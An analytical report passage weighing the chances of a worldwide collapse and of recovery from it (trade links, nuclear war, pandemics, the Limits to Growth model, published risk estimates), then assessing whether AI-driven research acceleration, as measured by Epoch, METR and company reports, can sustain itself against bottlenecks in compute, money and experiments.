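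Losses of skill through AI could come much faster than genetic change, but they need not continue. If every researcher became a fifth less effective, about the same proportional fall as in the colonoscopy study, eight years of 3% growth in the number of researchers would make up for it. Such losses would cancel that growth only if they recurred about every eight years.

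## Estimating the chance of a worldwide collapse and of recovery

A war or an epidemic that struck everywhere at once could stop research within months, whereas falling ability would slow it over generations. Past collapses, such as those of Bronze Age Greece and the western Roman Empire, were regional, but that record is reassuring only if regions still tend to collapse separately.

Suppose the world has five regions and each is in collapse 20% of the time (invented figures). All five would be in collapse at once about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵) if they collapsed independently, but 20% of the time if their collapses always coincided.

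Even a weak link between regions makes a worldwide collapse much more likely. Suppose one kind of disaster strikes every region at once and accounts for 2 percentage points of each region's 20%, while their other collapses remain independent. All five regions are then down together about 2% of the time, more than sixty times as often as without the shared disaster. A historian who studied one region at a time would find the same 20% with or without this link, and so couldn't tell from regional records alone how likely a worldwide collapse is.

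### How closely the world is linked

Exports and imports together equaled about a quarter of world output in 1970 and about 60% by 2008, and have stayed near that level since. Paolo D'Odorico and colleagues estimated in 2014 that roughly a quarter of the world's food crosses a border. In 2007 and 2008, India, Vietnam and other countries restricted rice exports to protect their own consumers, and the world price roughly tripled within months. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson attribute about 45% of the rise in rice prices in those years to governments shielding their home markets.

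Financial trouble spreads even faster. After losses on American mortgages brought down several large banks in 2008, world output fell in 2009 for the first time since the Second World War. But it fell by only about 1% and grew again the next year.

Electricity grids are much less connected. A blackout in India in July 2012 affected regions with about 600 million people, but it could not spread to another continent. Many grids could still fail together if a severe solar storm or a cyberattack hit them all. Repairs might take months or years, because few factories make the largest transformers.

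Links between regions also help them recover. American aid and trade helped western Europe rebuild after 1945. In 2020 air travel carried COVID-19 to almost every country within a few months, but scientists also shared the virus's genome in January, and people were receiving vaccines before the end of the year.

Trade in food can protect a region from its own bad harvests while exposing it to bad harvests elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five regions normally grows 25% more food than it eats and has an independent 10% chance each year of losing its whole harvest. Without trade, each region starves in one year out of ten. With trade, four good harvests can feed all five regions, so people go short only when at least two harvests fail, which happens in about 8% of years. If exactly two fail, everyone gets three quarters of what they need. Trade makes hunger rarer and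 much milder for each region, but all five go short together in about 8% of years instead of 0.001%. The example assumes that exporters keep selling in a bad year, which many did not do in 2008.

### Nuclear war

The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but a large war could still destroy most big cities in several countries. The main danger to everyone else is that enough soot from burning cities could reach the upper atmosphere to block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting.

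Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that the resulting famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Their estimates assume that countries stop trading food, and they depend on how much soot rises high enough to stay in the air. A team at the Los Alamos laboratory calculated in 2018 that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would send up far too little soot to cause a nuclear winter.

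Even in the worst of these estimates, billions of people survive. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson argue that Australia, New Zealand and a few other islands could probably keep feeding themselves through a nuclear winter. Those countries would still lose their suppliers of fuel, medicines and machine parts. Bostrom thinks an all-out war between Russia and the United States would be unlikely to cause extinction.

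### Pandemics

Disease kills people but leaves buildings, seeds and books intact. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans, yet most of their states and crafts survived. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people, or nearly 3% of humanity, without stopping economic growth for long.

The Americas fared much worse. After 1492, new diseases, war and enslavement reduced the population by about 90% in little more than a century, according to one widely cited estimate. The largest states also fell. Conquest makes it hard to tell how well people there would have recovered from disease alone.

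A designed pathogen could be worse than any natural one. Bostrom gives the example of a virus that spreads as easily as influenza and is as deadly as HIV. He adds that isolated groups could survive even if a disease killed everyone it infected, so humanity might avoid extinction after losing 95% of its members.

A less deadly disease could also cause a collapse if the people who run water, power and food supplies died or stayed at home. Those services mostly kept running during COVID-19, which the World Health Organization estimates caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. But COVID-19 killed fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it infected, so it is weak evidence about how workers would behave during a disease that killed 30 in 100.

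### How *The Limits to Growth* produces a collapse

In the third route, resource overshoot, growth itself causes the collapse, whereas war and disease would strike a growing economy from outside. Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) presented the best-known model of overshoot, World3, in *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials. The computer model follows population, industry, food, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. Meadows and colleagues called it "imperfect, oversimplified, and unfinished", but did not expect revisions to change their broad conclusions.

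Two feedback loops drive growth in World3. A larger population has more children, and more industrial capital produces more output to invest in further capital. But farmland and resources are finite, and pollution damages health and crops.

In the standard run, industry first uses the resources that are easiest to extract. As these run out, extraction takes a growing share of the world's capital and leaves less for everything else. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 units of capital, of which 5 wear out each year. Each unit that makes goods produces 0.4 units of output a year, and people invest a quarter of that output.

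| Capital needed for extraction | Yearly output of goods | Investment | Change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 9 | +4 |
| 50 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 70 | 12 | 3 | −2 |

Once capital starts to shrink, farms receive less fertiliser and machinery, food production falls, and more people die.

Delays turn what could be a gradual levelling off into an overshoot. In the model's default settings, persistent pollution takes 20 years to do its damage, and people take 20 years to notice changes in life expectancy. Population and industry therefore keep growing after they have passed the level the Earth can sustain. The geographer Jared Diamond calls a similar danger "creeping normalcy", in which people accept a slow decline because each year looks much like the last.

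Larger reserves delay the model's collapse by less than one might expect. Suppose a resource would last 100 years at today's rate of use, but use grows by 3% a year. It then runs out after 46 years. Twice as much of it would run out after 65 years.

### The runs compared with later data

The book predicted that growth would end at some time before 2100, and none of the turning points on its graphs comes before 2000, as Herrington (2021) points out in *Update to Limits to Growth*. Many people wrongly think it predicted that resources would run out by 1990. Bostrom makes a similar mistake when he groups the book with Ehrlich's as a forecast of collapse by the 1980s or 1990s.

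A revised version of the model did get a dated projection wrong. Nordhaus (1992) reports in *Lethal Model 2* that the base run in the 1992 sequel had food per person peaking in 1994 and then falling by 40% over three decades. The world's actual food supply per person rose by roughly a tenth, so by the early 2020s it was nearly twice what that run implied. The run also had industrial output per person peaking around 2010 and population around 2035. The modellers say their scenarios show how the system behaves and don't predict dates, but this run also had the direction of change in food per person wrong for thirty years.

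Herrington compared a 2004 version of the model with data on ten variables. The table shows the four scenarios she used and how often each was among the closest fits. If several scenarios tied, each one counted.

| Scenario | Main assumption | Outcome in the model | Variables for which it was among the closest fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical patterns continue | Collapse as resources run out | 4 |
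| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline without collapse, as technology becomes too expensive | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, with small families and a limit on industrial output | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

She concluded that the two best-fitting scenarios point to an end of growth within about a decade, but that the data cannot show whether a collapse would follow. Graham Turner's earlier comparisons, which used the 1972 version, found that the business-as-usual scenario fitted best.

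This is weaker support for the model than it may seem. The modellers had adjusted World3 to match data up to about 1990, so agreement with those data did not test the model. The scenarios also hardly diverge before 2020, so data up to 2019 provide little basis for choosing between them.

None of the four scenarios fitted the recent trends in food per person or death rates, the two variables that matter most for a fall in population. Herrington's figures imply that food per person was already falling in all four while the actual supply was still rising. In the business-as-usual scenario, it fell more than twice as fast as the actual supply grew.

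In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues used a computer to adjust up to 35 of the model's settings to match the past fifty years more closely, which cut the average error by 18%. In their new run, collapse still comes between 2024 and 2030 as resources run out, much as in the original standard run.

Some of the new settings are hard to believe. The fitted delay before pollution does its damage rose from 20 years to 116. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose to 102%, which is impossible. The fit for food got slightly worse, and the error for human welfare doubled. With so many adjustable settings, a computer can improve the overall fit without finding the right causes.

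Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable and that the model's relationships would probably change during a collapse. They also cite falls in the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, health and education, as signs that the decline had begun. Those falls came during the pandemic, and the index has since passed its 2019 level. World output and population were both still growing in 2025, though that was only the second year of the predicted window. A 2026 post on the blog The Seneca Effect, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, compares the new industrial curve with motor vehicle production, but output of a single product can fall for reasons unrelated to scarce resources.

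Newer models in the same tradition show less dramatic declines. Jorgen Randers, who co-wrote the original study, has accepted that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed. In 2012 he forecast that world output would stagnate around the middle of this century and then decline without collapsing. Earth4All, a model published for the book's fiftieth anniversary, includes social tension and differences between regions. In its pessimistic scenario, well-being falls over time, but without the sudden crash projected by the 1972 model.

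### The economists' objections

Economists objected from the start that World3 has no prices. Angry Bear's *Is the Ecological Salvation of the Human Species at Hand?* (2018) cites Robert Solow's complaint that nothing in the model makes people use less of a resource as it becomes scarce. In a real market, scarcity raises the price, so buyers use less, miners look for more and inventors look for substitutes.

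Herrington replies that governments have not raised taxes on scarce resources as Solow expected, and that subsidies for fossil fuels amount to 6.5% of world output. This reply is strong for pollution, which usually has no market price unless a government sets one, but weak for copper or oil, whose prices can rise without any tax. Nordhaus makes a similar distinction. He thinks that resource scarcity is unlikely to end growth, but that the planet might be unable to absorb the waste, or governments might fail to make polluters pay.

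Nordhaus also offers a simpler model in which scarcity can be overcome. With his estimates of each input's share of income:

Y = H × L^0.6 × R^0.1 × T^0.1 × K^0.2

Y is output, H is the level of technology, L is labour, R is the use of natural resources, T is land and K is capital. Land is fixed, and capital grows in line with output. Each year people use up a share μ of the remaining resources, so R falls at the rate μ. If technology improves at the rate h and population grows at the rate n, then:

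growth of Y = h + 0.6n − 0.1μ + 0.2 × growth of Y

Solving for the growth of Y and subtracting n gives:

growth of income per head = (h − 0.2n − 0.1μ) / 0.8

If n and μ are both 1%, income per head keeps rising as long as technology improves by more than 0.3% a year. In the basic World3 runs, by contrast, the relationships that govern crop yields and resource use don't improve with time, so scarcity eventually stops growth.

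The result depends on how easily people can replace one input with another. If resources are hard to replace, their share of income rises as they become scarce. If that share reached 0.5 (an invented figure) while land's stayed at 0.1, technology would have to improve by 1.1% a year to keep incomes from falling. Progress that fast is possible, but the slowdown in research productivity makes it less certain than Nordhaus's first figure implies.

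Other critics say the model's results depend too much on how its authors set it up. Two economists quoted in Resources for the Future's *Limits to the Growth Debate* made this point on the day of the book's launch. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) reports a later finding that the modellers had to tune some very sensitive settings to get their published results. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), a preprint, argues that the modellers designed the scenarios so that every path based on growth ends in collapse.

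World3 shows that overshoot is possible when a system has finite supplies, long delays and weak price signals. The climate fits that description better than minerals do. But Bostrom points out that the *Stern Review*, a British government report, estimated the cost of unchecked warming at 5 to 20% of consumption per person, while world output per person rose by about 860% in the twentieth century. His comparison suggests that the expected warming is unlikely to cause a worldwide collapse, though it doesn't rule out one from much stronger warming or from wars that warming helps to cause.

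### Published estimates of the risk

Scholars have put numbers on the danger, but they define it in different ways.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Leslie, 1996 | Humanity dies out | Five centuries | 30% |
| Nick Bostrom, 2002 | Extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of potential | No limit | At least 25% |
| Martin Rees, 2003 | Present civilisation fails to survive | Twenty-first century | At least 50% |
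| Toby Ord, 2020 | Extinction or a permanent loss of potential | A century | About 17% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | At least 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 9% (superforecasters), 20% (experts) |
| The same tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | By 2100 | 1% (superforecasters), 6% (experts) |

Rees wrote of "our present civilisation", but Bostrom reports his figure as the odds that humanity will survive. These are very different, because a collapse could end our civilisation and leave millions of people alive. Leslie based his estimate partly on the doomsday argument, which is a disputed inference from our place in the order of all human births. Ord assigned most of his total risk to AI and only about 0.1% to nuclear war.

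The tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, had the clearest definitions. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events over a few years, but nobody has shown that their skill extends to 2100. Experts may choose to study a danger because they already think it is serious. Bostrom notes a similar bias among authors, since people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it.

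None of these figures estimates the chance of a worldwide collapse as this report defines it, but multiplying them by other probabilities gives a rough estimate. If a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity has a 30% chance of causing a worldwide collapse, and a collapse has a 10% chance of being permanent (both figures are invented), the tournament's 9% and 20% imply a 2.7% to 6% chance of such a collapse by 2100, and a 0.3% to 0.6% chance of a permanent one. This leaves out collapses that begin without mass deaths. The result depends as much on the two invented probabilities as on the tournament's figures, and historical evidence about those two is very limited.

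### Kemp's *Goliath's Curse*

Luke Kemp, who worked with Scheffer on the study of ageing states, takes a historical approach in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He calls states and empires "Goliaths" because a few people in them dominate the rest by force. In his account, they arose where rulers could seize stored grain, control the best weapons and stop people from leaving. The rulers then took more and more, inequality grew, and the weakened society broke up when war, disease or drought struck.

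Kemp argues that ordinary people often lived better after a collapse because they escaped taxes and forced labour. He doesn't expect that to happen next time. Early farmers could still feed themselves when a state fell, but most people today depend on distant suppliers. Rulers now have nuclear weapons, and a single economic system covers the world.

His explanation is more useful for understanding who gains and loses from a collapse than for estimating how likely one is. It is hard to test whether inequality predicts a fall, because historians can seldom measure inequality in early states and many very unequal ones lasted for centuries. His case that a modern collapse would be worse is independent of that theory and rests on modern weapons and people's dependence on distant suppliers, both of which are easy to observe.

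### What survivors would need

Suppose a disaster kills 99% of humanity, leaving about 80 million people. If the population then grew by 1% a year, it would return to 8 billion in about 460 years.

Food might not be the first problem. The world usually stores about 800 million tonnes of grain, enough to feed 80 million people for about fifty years, though much of it would spoil before they could eat it. If a nuclear winter left most people alive, the same stocks would last only about half a year.

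Survivors would also need seed they could save from one harvest to the next. Many modern maize plants are hybrids whose offspring yield less, so farmers would want older varieties. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic holds more than a million samples of crop seed. When war cut researchers off from their seed bank near Aleppo in Syria, they withdrew samples from Svalbard in 2015. They grew new stocks in Lebanon and Morocco, relying on aircraft, laboratories and peace in both countries.

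Skills would be harder to replace than seed. If 3,000 people worldwide knew a specialised process, about 30 would survive, probably scattered across several continents. Books could preserve the theory but not all the tacit knowledge, and survivors might be unable to read digital records after the drives failed. But they could take refined metal from ruins instead of mining ore.

The most serious doubt about a second industrial revolution is whether there would be enough accessible energy. Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal used in England and Wales by 1850 with wood would have required woodland about one and a half times the size of England.

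A much smaller population would have more wood per person. The world has about 4 billion hectares of forest, or 50 hectares for each of 80 million survivors. If each hectare supplied one tonne of dry wood a year, everyone would have about 900 gigajoules of energy, more than ten times what the average person uses today. Much of that forest would be too remote to use, and wood cannot easily do everything that oil does. But Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal, and survivors could also use rivers and wind. If the population grew 1% a year, it would take about 230 years to rise tenfold, which would reduce the supply per person to roughly today's average use.

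### MacAskill's argument that recovery is likely

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity would probably recover even from a disaster that killed the great majority of people. Survivors would still have tools, buildings, libraries, and crops improved over thousands of years of farming. He uses Hiroshima as an example of resilience, since the city had some electricity and trams again within days of the atomic bomb and regained its pre-war population in little more than a decade. Europe also recovered from the Black Death.

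Both cases support a narrower claim than the one MacAskill needs, because neither shows what would happen if every region lost its industry at the same time. Hiroshima could be rebuilt with help from the rest of Japan and, later, American trade. The Black Death killed people without destroying their tools, and enough people survived in each region to continue most crafts.

His argument about food production is stronger. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so it probably didn't depend on a rare accident. Industrialisation began only once, perhaps because it required an unlikely combination of circumstances, or perhaps only because British methods spread before anyone else had time to develop their own. We can't tell which from a single case, but survivors who knew that engines and vaccines were possible would have a better chance of industrialising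 than people who had to imagine them.

MacAskill thinks enough accessible coal remains to help a society industrialise again, and he gives this as a reason to leave some of it in the ground. Recovery therefore looks more likely than not if millions of people survive with usable farmland. It could still take centuries, and it is much less certain if only thousands survive.

### Whether collapse could recur for ever

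Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible disaster that people would survive but never rebuild from. If he is right, the next question is whether the new civilisation would collapse too. He thinks an endless cycle of collapse and recovery is unlikely, because its cause would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that understand the danger, without ever killing everyone. If some civilisations could overcome it, one of them eventually would, and the cycle would end.

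If each cycle of collapse and recovery had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of ending in either extinction or lasting stability, the chance that humanity was still in the cycle would be 35% after 10 rounds and about 0.5% after 50.

That calculation requires the chance of escape to stay well above zero. If it began at 10% but halved with each cycle, the cycles would have about an 81% chance of never ending. The chance might fall like this if each civilisation left less fuel and metal for the next. But shortages that severe would probably also stop later civilisations from rising as high, so the cycles would shrink towards a low plateau. An endless cycle of full recovery and collapse still needs the fine balance that Bostrom describes.

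Vernor Vinge thought repeated collapse more plausible. His 2007 talk considered futures without a singularity, his term for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He first imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which large software projects keep failing, so people stop paying for better computers and strong AI never arrives. Software has since done much better than he imagined there, but his three long-run scenarios don't depend on why superhuman intelligence fails to appear.

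In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives nations back to nuclear confrontation, and an afternoon of war starts a decline that ends in human extinction. MAD stands for mutually assured destruction, the policy of deterring an attack by threatening to destroy the attacker. Vinge doubted some claims about nuclear winter, but he thought people had forgotten how dangerous the years from 1970 to 1990 were.

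In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully to about 3 billion and everyone gains a high standard of living. Better education and communication help people govern themselves wisely, and longer lives give them a personal stake in the distant future. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters and recoveries of different sizes follow one another for tens of thousands of years. The heroes are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers", who search the remains of old systems for lost tools.

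Comparing futures in which the singularity does not happen, Vinge wrote that he found the Wheel of Time "much more plausible" than the Golden Age, because sooner or later huge disasters happen even to people who plan well. He still regarded a singularity as the most likely outcome that was not a catastrophe. The organisers' summary of his talk calls the Wheel of Time the scenario he thought most probable, which readers can easily mistake for his overall forecast.

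Vinge and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, because Bostrom argues only against cycles that never end. If each cycle lasts a thousand years and has a 10% chance of escape, the rise and fall would continue for about 10,000 years on average, a fifth of the 50,000 years of future on Vinge's graphs. Vinge also admitted that almost nothing is known about how deep or long such cycles would be, and that the worst disaster might leave no survivors.

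His main proposal was to build self-sufficient settlements beyond the Earth. In the example of the five regions, if they are perfectly linked, all of them are down together 20% of the time. With a sixth, fully independent region that has the same 20% risk, all six would be down together only 4% of the time. But a settlement would provide this protection only if it could make its own medicines, machines and spare parts. A colony of a few thousand people would probably have too few specialists to do that, and in Henrich's model it would struggle to keep its hardest skills.

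## Judging whether AI removes the limits on research

If machines can do research, research effort could keep growing even while the population shrinks. A company with enough computers can start a thousand more copies of an AI system almost at once.

### If research input doubled every year

In the earlier model of idea production, technology's long-run growth rate is n/β, where n is the growth rate of research input and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI made research input double every year (an invented figure). With continuous compounding, n is ln 2, or about 69% a year. With β = 3:

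long-run growth of technology = 69% / 3 = 23% a year

Technology would then double every three years, compared with every 70 years at 1% growth. Starting from 1%, growth would get halfway to the new rate in about four and a half years.

If research input doubled every year for only ten years, that decade would contain as much research as almost 1,500 years at today's rate. Technology would reach about 3.6 times its present level, more than a constant number of researchers would achieve in a thousand years.

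These figures assume that machines can replace people in every part of research. If machines can do only some of the work, the parts that still need people will limit how fast research advances.

### The slowest part of research

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), Aghion, Jones and Jones apply an idea of the economist William Baumol, who noticed that services such as live music become relatively expensive because musicians can't play a quartet any faster. They suggest that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

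Suppose that a share u of research time stays the same, while machines do everything else s times as fast. Then:

total speed-up = 1 / (u + (1 − u)/s)

| Share of research time that stays the same | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times as fast | If the rest is 100 times as fast | If the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If a tenth of the work can't go any faster, research can never be more than ten times as fast as it is now, however good the machines become. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones calls such tasks "weak links". He points out that a person with a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive.

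The limit applies to the time a single project takes, so its effect on total research depends on why the last tenth is slow. If it requires human judgement, the number of able people still limits the total, and a shrinking population remains a problem. If it is waiting for an experiment, a laboratory with enough equipment can run a thousand experiments at once. Machines may also later learn to do some of the slow tasks.

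The bottleneck argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will make all research hundreds of times faster within a few years, but a weaker reason to expect a permanent plateau. But a one-time tenfold speed-up wouldn't prevent a plateau if research input then shrank. Machines would have to keep adding research input to prevent it.

### What AI systems could do by late 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one index of AI capabilities. It found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but several curves fitted the data well, so it couldn't determine the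 exact rate.

The index shows less sign of further acceleration since then. The best score on Epoch's index rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 15 a year that Epoch measured after April 2024.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the time horizon for programming tasks rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

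METR can no longer measure the best models well by this method. In May 2026 it estimated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Longer tasks are hard to add, because skilled people have to spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes. They are also harder to score, because a month of real research seldom has one correct answer.

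### What the companies report about their own research

AI companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but these are self-reported. The November 2026 update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents (AI systems that program on their own) succeed at research tasks. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

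OpenAI acknowledges in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) that some of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they gave to agents. By October, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. OpenAI did not report that discoveries also increased elevenfold.

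People still supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that the researchers who handled the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant. One said his idea worked well only after the assistant suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

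Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and tools in May 2026. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and humans supervised Claude's work.

### METR's inspection of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration,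 according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR published its own findings in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

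METR's data included models that Anthropic had not released, which helps explain why public scores show less acceleration. The estimated speed-up also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable choices, and 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index favours easily checked tasks and that the earlier growth rate may have been unusually low.

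METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though that estimate is very uncertain. If growth is 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised growth to about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic's August wording and METR's November finding are therefore more consistent than they sound. Together they suggest that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress substantially, perhaps by a little less than a factor of two.

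Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found informative, because Anthropic redacted it. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

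### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

Better AI speeds up AI research, which leads to better AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power.

They start with algorithmic efficiency, which triples when developers can reach the same capability with a third of the computing power. They estimate that a tripling adds about 7 points to the Epoch index. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been tripling each year, so they assume that tripling the effort eventually triples efficiency. The loop sustains itself if those 7 points make AI research three times as productive, which requires each point to raise productivity by about 15%.

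The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 index points. Its engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which comes to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is probably too high, so the gain per point was probably even smaller.

At 9% per point, a tripling of efficiency raises research effort by a factor of only about 1.9. On a logarithmic scale, each round of improvement leads to another about 0.56 times as large. If other inputs keep growing as before, the rounds add up to:

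1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.56) = 2.3

In this simplified calculation, feedback more than doubles the rate at which algorithms improve, yet progress would still slow if the other inputs stopped growing. METR's finding of a twofold acceleration is therefore compatible with a feedback loop that can't sustain itself. But the total speedup rises steeply as the feedback gets stronger. It would be tenfold if each round of feedback were 0.9 times the size of the one before, and would have no limit if each round were as large as the one before.

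The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so recent index points may have added more. Two of the paper's authors, in a note for METR (2026), call their calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A self-sustaining loop could also stop. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), rising research difficulty can end such a loop, and progress can be rapid without one.

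Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low apples. The robot may clear them very quickly, but people still have to pick the high ones. Growth can then look explosive for a while but slow down before machines have replaced human researchers.

### Limits on computing power, money and data

AI progress could level off if developers can't get much more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's total stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. Developers can make up the difference by putting a growing share of the world's chips into training, but only until they are using nearly all of them. Chip production also depends heavily on one company, TSMC in Taiwan, so a war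 there could interrupt it for years.

Money is another limit. Suppose spending on AI starts at 1% of world output and doubles every year, while output grows by 3% a year (invented figures). After seven years, AI spending would exceed world output. Computing power could keep growing for longer as chips became cheaper, but much more slowly.

Higher revenue makes it easier to pay for new data centres. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. This suggests that money wasn't an immediate obstacle, though revenue cannot keep growing eightfold a year for many years.

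Data centres also need land, electricity and local consent. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A developer can move a project elsewhere, but a shortage of power across many regions would be harder to avoid.

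Better algorithms may not make up for a shortage of chips, because many of them help only when developers also use more computing power. As an extreme example, Cunningham and colleagues consider a model in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or computing power, whichever is smaller. If computing power stays at 10 units, capability cannot exceed 100, however good the algorithms become.

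Some improvements also have limits. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, engineers can at most double its speed. Filtering poor text out of training data may likewise help only once. Data for later stages of training may be easier to expand, since AI can help write new exercises and check the answers. This works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can verify that an answer is right.

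METR found no sign of a limit on algorithms, computing power or data that would stop Anthropic's progress within the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this, because its view changed several times as it received more information. A twelve-month outlook also can't rule out a plateau in the 2030s.

### Experiments that people cannot hurry

AI research is unusually easy to speed up because its experiments run on computers, whereas biologists have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. *The Anti-Singularity*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that living things have no simple underlying rules to discover, because evolution built them by accumulating whatever worked. If so, even a very intelligent machine would have to learn about them largely by trial and error.

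Commenters replied that a machine could also do the trial and error, so the need for it would slow progress without stopping it. This is a convincing reason to expect progress to continue, but the delays could still be long. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of trials on patients. Even if AI made all the other work instant, the next drug would still take six years.

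AI could also help by choosing better drugs to test. If it raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many useful drugs, even though none would finish sooner. Forecasts that consider only how long a trial lasts leave out this gain, and those based on AI research don't account for the years that trials take.

### Forecasters who expect slowing or acceleration

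The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that AI progress through 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, the report says AI-assisted research could cause acceleration but stresses that the size of the effect is uncertain.

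The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in METR's time horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers recently moved much more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score. Raising this method's share from 1% to 50% gives it fifty times as much computing power without any growth in the total, but a developer can make that shift only once. The post's median forecast is still that AI will match people generally in three years, so a slower pace need not mean a plateau.

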